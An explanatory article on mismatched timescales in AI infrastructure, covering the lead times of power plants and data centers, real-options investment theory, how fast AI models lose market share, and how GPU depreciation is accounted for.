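# Mismatched planning horizons in AI: data centers, power plants, chip fabs, models and regulation

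## Lead times, lifetimes and the economics of committing early

Artificial intelligence (AI) depends on equipment that takes very different lengths of time to produce, and on laws that follow a separate timetable. A developer such as OpenAI or Google can train a new model version (a fixed set of learned weights sold under a given name) in months, and usually replaces it within about a year. The model runs on accelerators, the chips (mostly graphics processors, or GPUs) that do the heavy computation, and chipmakers release a new generation about every year. Factories called fabs make the chips, which go into data centers. Many data centers belong to hyperscalers, the companies that run them on the largest scale, such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The data centers need power plants and transmission lines, which take years to build and decades to pay off.

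Investors and utilities have to commit to slow-to-build infrastructure before they know how faster-changing technology will develop. A utility that decides today to build a gas plant for an AI company is betting on electricity demand in the 2030s and beyond, from future models running on chips that have not been designed yet. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs model that implies about $765 billion of AI capital spending in 2026 and about $1.6 trillion in 2031. *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes the consultant Rob Gramlich on a "mismatch in timing" between technology companies, which move fast, and utilities, which have to study how thousands of connected parts will work together before they add anything.

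### Three durations

Lead time is the time from the decision to build something until it works. Asset life is how many years the owner can use it, or how many years the owner takes to recover its cost. Contract term is how many years a customer has promised to pay. For the same project, one of these periods can be short and another very long.

Published estimates agree on which projects take longer, but less on the exact lead times. The economist Lynne Kiesling (2024), in *Data Center Electricity Use II*, put a data center at 18 to 24 months and new electricity infrastructure at up to 10 or even 20 years. The analysis firm S&P Global estimates one to two years for a data center's permits plus 12 to 14 months for construction, and around six years for a gas plant from planning to completion. Santiago Gallino, who teaches operations at the Wharton School, estimates that a power plant takes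 most of a decade. Figures in the table without a named source are rough industry norms, and individual projects differ considerably from them.

| | Lead time | Asset life | Usual contract term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Months, according to Gallino | About a year as a leading product, somewhat longer on sale | Pay per use, or a subscription by the month or year |
| Accelerator | Months to a year from order to delivery | 5 to 6 years in company accounts | From hourly rental to about 5 years |
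| Data center | 1 to 3 years, from the estimates of Kiesling and S&P Global | 20 to 40 years for the building, less for cooling and electrical gear | Leases of 10 to 20 years |
| Gas plant | About 6 years, according to S&P Global | 30 to 40 years | 10 to 20 years, or none where a utility's customers pay |
| Transmission line | Up to 10 or even 20 years, according to Kiesling | 40 years or more | Usually none: grid users pay through regulated charges |
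| Fab | 2 to 5 years | Decades for the building, 5 to 10 years for the tools | Orders of a few months to a few years |
| Major law | 3 to 5 years (the EU's AI Act took from April 2021 to August 2024 to enter into force) | Until a legislature changes it | None |

It is common to hear data centers described as decades-long projects, and the table shows where that goes wrong. The building itself goes up in one to three years. The financing and the power supply are what run for decades: the lease, the debt behind the lease, and the power plant whose cost a utility will still be collecting long after the first chips have gone to scrap. (A missing part can spoil even the short figure. Large power transformers take about two and a half years to procure, by Gallino's estimate, and a finished hall without one does no work.)

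This distinction determines how each industry can react to bad news. Demand for data centers could fall short if businesses adopt AI more slowly than expected, chips and models become more efficient, or the work moves elsewhere. Builders can then start fewer data centers within about a year, as S&P Global points out, but developers of large power plants cannot adjust that quickly. The firm expects electric cars, electric heating and new factories to use much of any spare power. That is plausible for a plant on a well-connected grid, but this new demand would help much less with a line or substation that serves one site.

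Three things can go wrong when these durations collide, and each has a name.

Lock-in is a state in which past commitments make changing course costly, even when a better option has appeared. Suppose a utility has spent 70 on a plant that costs 100, and someone now offers an equally good alternative for 50. The utility would have chosen the alternative at the start, but finishing its own plant is now cheaper because it takes only another 30.

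Stranded cost is the part of an investment still unpaid when the demand behind it disappears. If a utility spreads the cost of a gas plant evenly over 30 years, and the customer who prompted it leaves after a 15-year contract, half the cost is still unpaid.

A governance gap is a period when a technology is in use but the rules for it do not exist, do not yet apply or no longer fit.

### The value of waiting

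Under the simplest investment rule, a firm builds whenever the expected benefits exceed the cost. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) showed that this rule omits the value of waiting when an investment is irreversible, as many are. Once a firm makes such an investment, it cannot get the money back, and it has given up the chance to learn more and decide later. That chance has value, much as a financial option does, so the expected benefits must exceed the cost by at least that value. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* became the standard account of this idea.

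In the usual mathematical version, a project's value V grows at an average rate μ with random swings of size σ, the firm discounts the future at a rate ρ, and building costs I. The firm should invest once V reaches

V* = β / (β − 1) × I,

where β is a number above 1 that depends on μ, σ and ρ. The closer β is to 1, the longer the firm holds out. Delaney (2022), in *The Impact of Operational Delay on Irreversible Investment under Knightian Uncertainty*, uses illustrative values of 10% for growth, 20% for volatility and 20% for the discount rate. With those numbers β is about 1.74, and a project that costs 100 has to be worth about 235 before building at once is the best choice. The simple rule would have approved it at 101.

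A smaller example leaves out discounting. A plant costs 100. If the firm builds now, the plant will be worth 180 if demand is high, which has a probability of 0.6, and 40 if demand is low. Its expected value is 0.6 × 180 + 0.4 × 40 = 124. The expected gain is therefore 24, so under the simple rule the firm should build.

Suppose instead that the firm waits until it knows what demand will be. If demand is low, it doesn't build and loses nothing. If demand is high, it builds late, and the plant is worth less than 180 because it has missed some of the good years. Waiting is better than building at once if the late plant is worth more than 140. If it is worth 150, waiting gains 0.6 × (150 − 100) = 30 on average, compared with 24 from building at once. If it is worth 130, waiting gains only 0.6 × (130 − 100) = 18.

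Waiting spares the firm a 40% chance of losing 60, but leaves it with a 60% chance of earning less from a late plant than it would have from an early one. The choice depends on how likely the firm thinks high demand is. If it puts that chance at 80%, it should wait only if the late plant is worth more than 165. An enthusiastic AI developer and a cautious utility can therefore disagree about when to build the same plant even if both calculate correctly.

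A longer lead time weakens the case for waiting because it lowers the value of a plant started late. Suppose the firm will learn in three years whether demand is high, high demand would begin then, and each year of it the firm misses costs 20. If the lead time is three years or less, a plant started today is ready when the boom begins, while one started when the firm gets the news misses a full lead time of high demand. The late plant is worth 150 with a lead time of a year and a half, and 130 with two and a half years. With these numbers, the better choice switches from waiting to building now at a lead time of two years.

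A long lead time favors building early over building late, but it is not a reason to build. With a lead time over three years, even a plant begun today misses part of the boom. With one over five years, building now loses money on average and building late is certain to lose money, so the firm should do neither.

### How slow construction can hurry a decision

In "Investment Lags" (1996), Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange studied the general case and found that a long construction lag can weaken or reverse the standard result that uncertainty makes firms delay investment. When it reverses, a firm facing more uncertainty invests sooner. Maoz modified their model to get an exact solution in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* (2008). In the modified model, uncertainty can only discourage investment if the lag is short. If the lag is long enough, moderate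 uncertainty encourages investment and extreme uncertainty discourages it, and the range of uncertainty that encourages investment widens as the lag grows.

The version closest to the AI build-out, *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000), models an electric utility whose demand grows randomly, by an average of 350 megawatts (MW) a year. Idle capacity costs the utility $100 per kilowatt a year, and a shortage costs $250. The utility cannot cancel a plant once construction has begun, so it counts plants under construction as finished capacity when it plans.

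They then raised the uncertainty from a standard deviation of 10 MW to 450 MW under two construction times. When plants took one year to build, the firm delayed its next plant by about a year and made it bigger. When plants took eight years, it started the next one slightly earlier and barely changed the size. This is because a firm that can build instantly only has to worry about excess capacity, since it can fix a shortage immediately, while a firm that needs eight years also has to worry about shortages, and the two risks have roughly offsetting effects on its decision.

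Average spare capacity also rose with uncertainty, from a shortfall of about 20 MW to a surplus of about 292 MW in the eight-year case, but only from 44 to 133 MW in the one-year case. When construction is slow and demand is uncertain, a sensible utility carries more capacity than it expects to need, and someone has to pay for the surplus even if nobody has made a mistake.

The effect of uncertainty depends heavily on the shortage cost. If the firm does not discount the future and the shortage cost is $250, uncertainty stops affecting its plan once construction takes longer than about 0.8 years. At a shortage cost of $10, that threshold rises to 7.2 years. If a data center agrees to use less power when the grid is short, shortages therefore cost less and the utility regains some of its freedom to wait.

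The result may not fully carry over to AI, because the modeled utility knows its average growth rate, and nobody knows how fast AI's electricity demand will be growing in 2035. Delaney studied an investor who does not trust the odds and plans for the worst plausible growth rate. When the investor does trust them, a delay between deciding and operating lowers the threshold for investing, because the project's value grows in the meantime. With the numbers above, a two-year delay lowers the threshold from 235 to about 192. If the investor distrusts the odds enough, the worst plausible growth rate is negative, and the delay raises the threshold. The model is simple, in that the investor receives a single payment and bears the cost only when the project starts operating, but it identifies an important condition: a long lead time is a reason to hurry only for those who are fairly confident that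 demand will grow. Sarkar and Zhang (2013), in *Implementation lag and the investment decision*, likewise found that the effect of a lag depends on how fast the project grows and how easily the owner can reverse it.

Evidence from firms mostly supports caution. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (1996) found that uncertainty lowered investment among US manufacturers, as the theory of irreversible investment predicts. But most manufacturing equipment takes far less time to install than a power plant, so this finding is a better test of the theory for short lead times than for long ones.

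*AI for AI* (2026) includes a limit on investment that these examples omit. It models an investor who adds power supply while data center demand arrives in blocks of 225 MW, about 26 a year. Building is profitable where supply is scarce and data center demand is high, but each new plant reduces the revenue of the plants already running, which limits how much more is worth adding.

### Who carries the loss

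All of this assumes that whoever makes the decision also bears the loss, which is often untrue in US electricity. Where a utility owns its power plants, a state commission reviews the cost of each plant and lets the utility recover it from the bills of ordinary customers, or ratepayers, over the plant's life, plus a return on the part not yet recovered. If a large customer leaves early, the remaining cost stays in those bills unless a contract or the commission assigns it to someone else.

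In the example, when demand is low, the plant that cost 100 is worth 40, so someone loses 60. If ratepayers absorb half of that loss, the owner's expected gain from building now rises from 24 to 36, which beats the 30 from waiting. If they absorb all of it, the gain is 48, and no late plant can do better. The gain rises only because the owner bears less of the loss, which also gives the owner less reason to wait for information. Gallino warns that if the industry overbuilds, ratepayers will pay for the stranded assets for decades. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Osmonbekov that utilities have begun to ask data center developers for more money to guard against this. She also expects 50 to 60% of data center projects to miss the one-to-two-year schedule that companies hope for, so a utility's equipment can also be ready before the customer's building is.

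### Rules under the same uncertainty

Lawmakers face a version of the builder's problem. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described it in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life it is easy to control, but too little is known about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how this lock-in develops as people and institutions arrange themselves around the technology, and those who gain from it resist controls that would once have met no opposition.

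The comparison with the power plant has an important limit. A firm that waits keeps its own choice open, but a legislature that waits may have fewer choices later because everyone else keeps building in the meantime.

Gary Marchant and other legal scholars describe a related "pacing problem", in which technology changes faster than legislatures, agencies and courts can act, so some rules are obsolete and some activities have no rules at all. *The pacing problem, the Collingridge dilemma, technological determinism* (2018), a post on the blog Technology Liberation Front, treats Collingridge's dilemma as, in a sense, a restatement of this problem. The two overlap but have different remedies. A faster legislature would cure the pacing problem but do little for Collingridge's dilemma, because passing a law in three months instead of three years doesn't help if nobody yet knows what the technology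 will do.

Collingridge advised making mistakes easier to correct. Genus and Stirling list his suggestions, among them keeping several technical options open, choosing designs that still perform tolerably when a forecast is wrong, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones that need specialized, expensive infrastructure. Power planners face this tradeoff too. Four small plants ordered one at a time usually cost more per megawatt than one big one, but the utility can stop after the first, second or third.

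## How fast an AI model loses its market

The table of lead times and lifetimes gave a model version about a year as a leading product, but sales records suggest that the period is shorter. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed individual versions week by week and found that a leading one typically loses half of its market share in about three months. A data center's owner can mostly ignore this because the next model needs computing too, but the exceptions could be expensive.

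### Half the share in twelve weeks

The sales records come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from nearly every major developer. Its customers, mostly software companies, name the model they want in each request, so they can switch suppliers by editing a few characters of code. They pay the developer's list price plus a small fee. Developers charge by the token, a word fragment that models read or write, and OpenRouter publishes how many tokens each model handles. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the weekly token counts from February 2024 to October 2026, mostly from old copies of the site in the Internet Archive, and added list prices and test scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The linked data cover 358 model versions from 41 developers.

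When a developer releases an improved model under the same name, the old version usually stays on sale under a label that includes a date, and the study counts the two as separate products. A version's capability therefore never changes after release. Its price rarely changes either, as developers changed the list prices of fewer than 5% of their closed versions in an average month. If a closed version loses business, the likely reason is competition from other models on sale.

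The researchers calculated each version's share of all spending on the platform, starting four weeks after launch so that buyers had time to try it. They focused on frontier versions, which ranked in the top tenth for capability when they arrived. The median frontier version had lost half of its share twelve weeks later, three quarters after twenty weeks and about 96% after a year. OpenAI's GPT-4o climbed to 18% of spending after its release in May 2024 but was below 1% a year after launch. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had more than 80% of spending in early 2025, fell faster, losing three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release.

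Developers keep old versions running long after most buyers have left. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French developer Mistral publish shutdown dates, and across 141 versions the median time from release to shutdown was sixteen months. The median ranged from ten months at Google to eighteen at OpenAI. The final shutdown notice typically comes eleven months after release, when a version's share has fallen to 2.5% of its peak and it has earned 88% of its lifetime revenue on OpenRouter. Spreading a model's cost evenly over sixteen months would therefore recognize most of its loss in value too late, and using the five or six years over which companies depreciate servers would delay this much further.

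OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, which limits how far these numbers apply. Many of them build coding agents and pay partly for the option to switch. The data don't include large companies with negotiated contracts, and these companies probably switch more slowly because they have to test a new version in their own systems first. The data also leave out AI developers' own consumer apps, where turnover may be at least as fast because a company such as OpenAI can change the default model for all its users on release day. Twelve weeks is a good estimate for customers who can switch easily, but probably too short for those under contract.

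### Why a model that does not wear out loses value

An AI model released in 2024 answers questions today as it did then, but its value falls because buyers compare it with the alternatives.

The study's model of this starts by giving each version on sale an "appeal" that depends on its capability, price and other features. One extra unit of capability multiplies the appeal by e^θ, where θ measures how sensitive demand is to capability. A version's market share, s, is its own appeal divided by the total appeal of everything on sale. After release its own appeal stays put, while rivals keep adding better models to the total. If the rivals' capability grows by g units a year, their appeal grows at the rate θg. They make up 1 − s of the market, so the total grows at θ(1 − s)g, and the frozen version's share shrinks at the same rate:

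rate of decay = θ × (1 − s) × g.

Zhang and colleagues estimated θ at 2.74, with capability measured in standard deviations across the models on sale. At that value, a lead of one standard deviation multiplies a version's share by about fifteen. The frontier advanced by 1.03 standard deviations a year, and a typical frontier version had an average of 1.6% of the market in its first year. The rate of decay is then

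2.74 × 0.984 × 1.03 ≈ 2.78 a year.

The rate of 2.78 a year is continuous, so the share left after a year is e^−2.78, or about 6%. The share halves every 0.69 / 2.78 = 0.25 years, or thirteen weeks. A direct measurement of the rate at which other products took share from frontier versions in their first year, which doesn't use θ or g, gave 2.56. The formula is simple but overestimates the rate by only about 8%.

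Newer models from other developers took about 80% of the lost share. The developer's own newer models took 10 to 14%, or about a third if buyers prefer to stay with a developer they already use. Price cuts accounted for almost none of the loss.

The four-fifths figure is less certain than the twelve weeks. Comparable rivals arrive more than once every two weeks over a leading model's life, so there are hardly any months without one to compare against. The researchers therefore had to infer which models gained at others' expense, by assuming that versions at least 26 weeks old with unchanged prices had constant appeal. On that assumption, rivals account for 84% of the loss, but with a cutoff of 52 weeks they account for 53%. The calculation also uses only 28 versions. Rivals are the largest cause with either cutoff, but their exact share could be quite different.

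Under the same formula, a developer with 27% of the market that stopped releasing models would lose share at a rate of 2.07, or about 87% of its share in a year. Even if every closed developer stopped at once, each would lose about 40% of its share in a year to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months.

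### Coding, role-play and translation

OpenRouter sorts requests by use, so Zhang and colleagues could repeat the measurement within each category.

| Use | Share of classified tokens | Time for a frontier version to lose half its share |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | 9 weeks |
| Technology | 22% | 14 weeks |
| Science | 10% | 15 weeks |
| Finance | 2.5% | 19 weeks |
| Legal | 0.9% | 22 weeks |
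| Role-play | 10% | 29 weeks (about seven months) |
| Health | 0.8% | 38 weeks |
| Translation | 0.9% | No decay found |

The formula explains much of this variation. Programmers pay close attention to capability because a coding agent that cannot fix a bug is of little use to them, and θ is 3.0 for programming, compared with 0.5 for trivia. With each category's own θ in the formula, the predicted decay matched the actual decay almost exactly on average. This held even when the test used only versions released after the period used to estimate θ.

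Translation is the clear exception. The formula predicts that a version should lose half its share in about 22 weeks, but the researchers found no decline. They think this is because translation customers keep adopting a new version for most of its first year, which hides the losses. When they measured from each version's peak instead, the share fell at about a third of the predicted rate.

Programming makes up half of the traffic, so the twelve-week figure mostly reflects how programmers behave. If AI spending spreads to law, health or customer service, the average model may keep its customers longer, even if AI developers release new models as often as they do now.

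### What a short model life means for a data center

A model version can lose market share and still earn steady revenue if the market grows fast enough. For example, 12% of a $100 market is $12, and so is 1% of a $1,200 market. This is roughly what happened on OpenRouter, where total spending grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier version's first year. The median version still on sale at the end of that year was earning only 8% less than it had four weeks after launch.

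That result depends heavily on OpenRouter's growth. The largest developers' total revenue grew three to four and a half times a year. If OpenRouter had grown at those rates, the median version's revenue would have fallen by 67 to 78%. Outside OpenRouter, then, a leading model probably earns far less after a year.

Most of that loss falls on the developer that paid for the training. A data center operator sells the use of chips, and a new version of a model generally runs on the same chips as the old one. The operator loads different weights and keeps the same cooling, substation and power contract. If customers switch to another developer's model, that developer needs the computing capacity that the first one no longer needs.

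Zhang and colleagues calculated that a model version repays its development cost only if its annualized revenue reaches about three times that cost within a month of launch, assuming 60% of revenue is left after the cost of serving customers. For a $1 billion training run, that means annualized revenue of roughly $3 billion. Developers keep investing because much of what they gain, such as methods and data, carries over to the next version. The study estimates that this carried-over capability loses 40 to 50% of its value in a year, compared with 96% for the version itself.

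A landlord with a fifteen-year lease will be paid in full only if the tenant keeps releasing competitive models for fifteen years. For the two closed-model developers with reported finances, the study found that 2025 revenue, after the cost of running the models, did not cover that year's loss in the models' value, unless one leaves out the cost of serving OpenAI's non-paying users. If a tenant fails, a more successful rival may want the building, or it may already have enough space.

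A fall in total demand would be worse, since rivals wouldn't need the space either. This is plausible because AI keeps getting cheaper. On OpenRouter, the price of a given level of capability fell by 71% a year, so customers had to buy about 3.4 times as much each year to keep total spending constant.

So far they have bought far more than that. OpenRouter's weekly traffic rose from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini business, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and that this spending was growing four times a year, compared with three times for OpenAI.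 The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

These figures are evidence against an imminent collapse in demand, but companies are building for growth, so some buildings could stand empty even if demand keeps rising. A campus sized for a fourfold increase would have unused space if demand only doubled.

The kind of computing could also change. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips are evidently much better at running agents than their arithmetic speed suggests, so older chips fall behind faster than that speed alone would imply. A data center can usually take new chips if its power and cooling can handle them.

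Location is harder to fix. A large training run links many thousands of chips, usually at one site, which can be far from any customer. An operator can spread the work of serving customers over many sites, and a nearby site gives quicker replies for a voice assistant or a search engine. A remote campus built for training would lose value if developers moved their spending to such services. It would lose much less if the growth came from agents that work for hours on one task, because a delay of a tenth of a second doesn't matter for that work. Agent work has been growing quickly, so for now the risk to remote campuses looks smaller than one might expect.

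### Whether the cycle is getting shorter

Developers are releasing models more often. Anthropic went nearly fifteen months between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4, although it released better mid-sized models in between. In the fourteen months after Opus 4, it released six more versions of Opus.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. According to release dates from Epoch AI, a new model took first place on the index about every ten weeks between September 2024 and June 2025, and about every six and a half weeks over the following year. But the average improvement shrank from 2.7 points to 1.9, so the top score rose at close to 15 points a year in both periods.

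The decay formula includes g, the growth of rivals' capability, but not the number of releases. Splitting one large improvement into two small ones should therefore make a model's decline smoother but not much faster. A model's life gets shorter only if progress speeds up or buyers care more about capability.

Progress sped up in 2024. Since then the top score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without "reasoning", which means working through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a speedup on three of four measures. Those three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Models also lose customers fastest in programming, which is probably connected to the speedup.

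The evidence for a second speedup comes mainly from inside one company. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The speedup was 1.9 times on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, but 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

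Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The published estimate also relies partly on models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump and no lasting change of pace, but argues that the internal models rule out that reading. The public models are still the ones that matter for the market, because customers cannot switch to unreleased models.

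Under the formula, the thirteen-week half-life would fall to about nine weeks if the whole industry's released models improved 1.4 times as fast as before, and to six and a half weeks if they improved twice as fast. Buyers' behavior may partly offset this. Zhang and colleagues found that θ fell by about a fifth after May 2025, as traffic concentrated on a few top models that differed little in capability. Buyers have less reason to switch to a slightly better model when the leading models are all good enough for the job.

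A half-life of six weeks would give developers even less time to earn back the cost of training. Faster progress also makes it harder for utilities to forecast demand for computing.

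## Yearly chip generations, five-year accounts and the Abilene expansion

A data center's operator can switch to a new AI model by loading different weights, but someone has to buy new chips, which are the most expensive thing in the building. Nvidia, which makes most AI accelerators, used to release a new generation about every two years and now releases one every year. As of March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*, Nvidia planned to release Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, in the second half of 2026, an improved Rubin in 2027 and a new design, Feynman, in 2028. Wholly new designs therefore still arrive about every two years. Hyperscalers spread the cost of a server over five or six years, during which Nvidia will release five or six newer products.

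### How long a server lasts in the accounts

A company that buys a server does not count the whole price as an expense that year. It divides the price over the server's useful life, usually into equal yearly charges called depreciation. The part it has not yet charged is the server's book value. A longer useful life makes each charge smaller and the reported profit larger, although the company has paid the same cash. For $100 billion of equipment with no resale value, the choice looks like this:

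| Useful life | Yearly charge | Book value after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $16.7 billion | $50 billion |
| 5 years | $20 billion | $40 billion |
| 4 years | $25 billion | $25 billion |
| 3 years | $33.3 billion | Nothing |

The total is $100 billion in every row, so a longer useful life only postpones the expense. The postponement is large for a company in the middle of a build-out. If a company buys $100 billion of equipment every year, its depreciation in the third year is $50 billion with a six-year life and $100 billion with a three-year life. By the sixth year both methods give $100 billion, because the six-year method is then spreading the expense of six years of purchases. If the company keeps increasing its purchases, depreciation stays lower with the six-year life.

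Amazon has changed its estimates of how long its servers last three times since 2022. According to filings collected in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*, it raised the estimate from four years to five in 2022 and to six in 2024, which cut depreciation by $3.2 billion in 2024. In January 2025 it cut the estimate back to five years for some of its servers and networking equipment, citing the "increased pace of technology development", particularly in AI. This added $1.4 billion to that year's depreciation. Amazon also took a charge of about $920 million on equipment it had decided to retire early (Cooper, 2026, *Hyperscaler depreciation*).

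In the same month, Meta lengthened the useful life of most of its servers and network equipment to five and a half years, and predicted this would lower its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion. Meta later said in its annual report, quoted by Hudson Labs, that the change had cut depreciation by $2.92 billion and raised net income by $2.59 billion.

Two companies buying similar machines changed their useful-life estimates in opposite directions within weeks. Critics took this as a sign that managers choose whichever number suits them. Cooper disagrees, because accounting rules define useful life as how long a particular company expects to use an asset, and that varies between companies. Amazon rents computing to customers who can ask for the newest chip. Meta runs its own advertising and social networks, so it can decide on its own to move old chips to easier work. This explains why their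 estimates might differ, but investors cannot tell from it whether either estimate is right.

Some smaller companies were still lengthening the accounting lives of their servers in 2026. The content-delivery company Fastly went from five years to six, according to Hudson Labs. In a much bigger change, Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that it was extending the useful life of its data center and office buildings from 15 years to 25. It expected the change to have almost no effect on the coming year's operating income but a considerable effect on its reported capital spending.

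The reason is that US accounting generally treats a lease as a purchase if it covers most of the asset's remaining life, and companies commonly set the threshold at 75%. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one. Microsoft can therefore rent the same building on the same terms and leave it out of capital spending. It adjusted its 2026 capital spending forecast to about $175 billion for this reason, and otherwise left its investment plans unchanged. Capital spending figures now leave out some of the build-out.

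A building with a 25-year life will hold about four successive sets of servers that each last six years. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) describe these short reinvestment cycles, together with uncertain demand, as a medium-term risk to the economy but not a current drag on it.

### Burry's $176 billion

In late 2025, Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crash, accused the hyperscalers of overstating their profits by assuming that their chips last longer than they do. He called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" and estimated that it would understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

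The estimate comes to about $59 billion a year, the difference in annual depreciation between a six-year and a three-year life on roughly $350 billion of equipment. Hyperscalers have easily bought that much. The three-year life is more doubtful, and Nvidia disputed it in a memo to analysts in November 2025. It argued that customers depreciate its chips over four to six years because they use them that long, and that the A100, released in 2020, was still running at high utilization. Nvidia has an obvious interest here, since a chip's price is easier to justify if the chip lasts six years instead of three.

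Burry's critics and supporters often argue about different things, because a chip can be busy without being worth its book value. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, separates several values that people in the debate confuse. These are the chip's value to the company that runs it, its value to a second-hand buyer, and what it would cost today to buy the same amount of computing. When computing gets cheaper quickly, that cost can drop far below book value while the chip is in constant use.

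Such a drop may not appear in the accounts for years. Under US rules, a company has to write equipment down only if the undiscounted cash it expects from using and eventually selling it is less than the book value. Companies usually apply this test to a group of assets, so chips that have lost value will rarely be written down if the data center they belong to is profitable.

A company that plans to sell its servers after three years for half of what it paid should depreciate only the other half over that time. On $100 billion of equipment, that is $16.7 billion a year, the same as if it kept the servers for six years and then scrapped them. So replacing servers every three years is compatible with the hyperscalers' depreciation figures if buyers will pay half the original price for three-year-old servers.

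Cooper thinks the accounting rules are a bigger problem than the honesty of the estimates. International rules require a company to depreciate each significant part of an asset separately, as airlines do with an aircraft's frame and engines, but US rules do not. If a $100 installation consists of $60 of chips that last four years and $40 of other equipment that lasts ten, separate depreciation comes to $15 plus $4, or $19, in the first year. A company that depreciated the whole installation over its weighted average life of 6.4 years would charge about $15.60. It would understate the first-year cost by almost a fifth, even if all its estimates were reasonable.

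Changes to a server's estimated life also affect only future depreciation. If a company is depreciating a $100 server over six years and decides after three that it will last only four, it does not restate earlier results. It charges $16.70 in each of the first three years and $50 in the fourth. A company that waits for overwhelming evidence before shortening its estimate will therefore report the added expense all at once.

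### What an old chip is still worth

Chips rarely wear out within six years. Zeoli (2026) points out in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that Google's cloud service withdrew its last P100 chips nine years after their launch, and Microsoft's withdrew the V100 after eight. Chip failure was not the reason in either case. The often-quoted failure rate of 9% a year for the H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2022, comes from a Meta training run in which chip and memory faults interrupted work on 16,384 H100s 220 times in 54 days. But operators can clear most memory faults with a restart. At an American supercomputing center with 1,056 A100s and H100s, staff replaced six, a rate of less than 1% a year for either type.

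Second-hand prices give a less comfortable answer. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected eBay prices and found that by March 2026 a V100 that cost $10,000 at launch was selling for about $60, and a $12,000 A100 (the version with 40 gigabytes of memory) for about $1,900. They fitted the prices to the curve

P(t) = P₀ × e^(−(t/τ)^β),

where P₀ is the launch price, t is the chip's age in months and τ sets the time scale. A β above 1 means that the chip loses a larger percentage of its value each month as it ages. They estimated τ = 48.3 and β = 2.43 for the V100, and τ = 61.7 and β = 4.66 for the A100. The table sets their curves beside the book value of a chip bought at launch and depreciated over six years.

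| Age | V100 resale price | A100 resale price | Book value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 37% of launch price | 73% | 33% |
| 5 years | 18% | 42% | 17% |
| 6 years | 7% | 13% | 0% |

Both chips held at least as much of their value as the six-year schedule assumes, which counts against Burry's argument. But the comparison applies only to a company that bought at release, and hyperscalers keep buying a chip for a year or two afterward. A company that paid full price for a V100 two years after its release still had half the cost on its books three years later, when the market valued the chip at 18% of that price.

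The H100 shows the same split. A used one cost about $18,500 in March 2026, or 58% of a list price of roughly $32,000 in 2024. On a six-year schedule, a company that had paid that list price in September 2022 would have had 42% of it left on its books, well below the used price. If it had bought the chip in March 2024, it would have had 67% left, which is above the used price. Whether the hyperscalers' chips are on their books for more than they would sell for therefore depends largely on when in a chip's life they do most of their buying, which they don't publish.

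Chip rents rose sharply during 2026, which benefited the hyperscalers. 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that an hour on an H100 cost $3.28 in early September on the trading platform Ornn, 22% more than a month before. The four-year-old chip rented for about 70% of the price of its successor, the H200, and half the price of a Blackwell B200. By late November H100 rents had risen nearly 60% in a year, according to 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), while Nvidia's shares had lost almost half their value since October.

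These prices are rough. For mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a median advertised rate of $3.53, well above the $2.74 customers were actually paying. Even at the lower rate, an H100 that is always rented brings in $24,000 a year before electricity and other running costs. A chip that earns this much in its fifth year has a useful life of more than three years.

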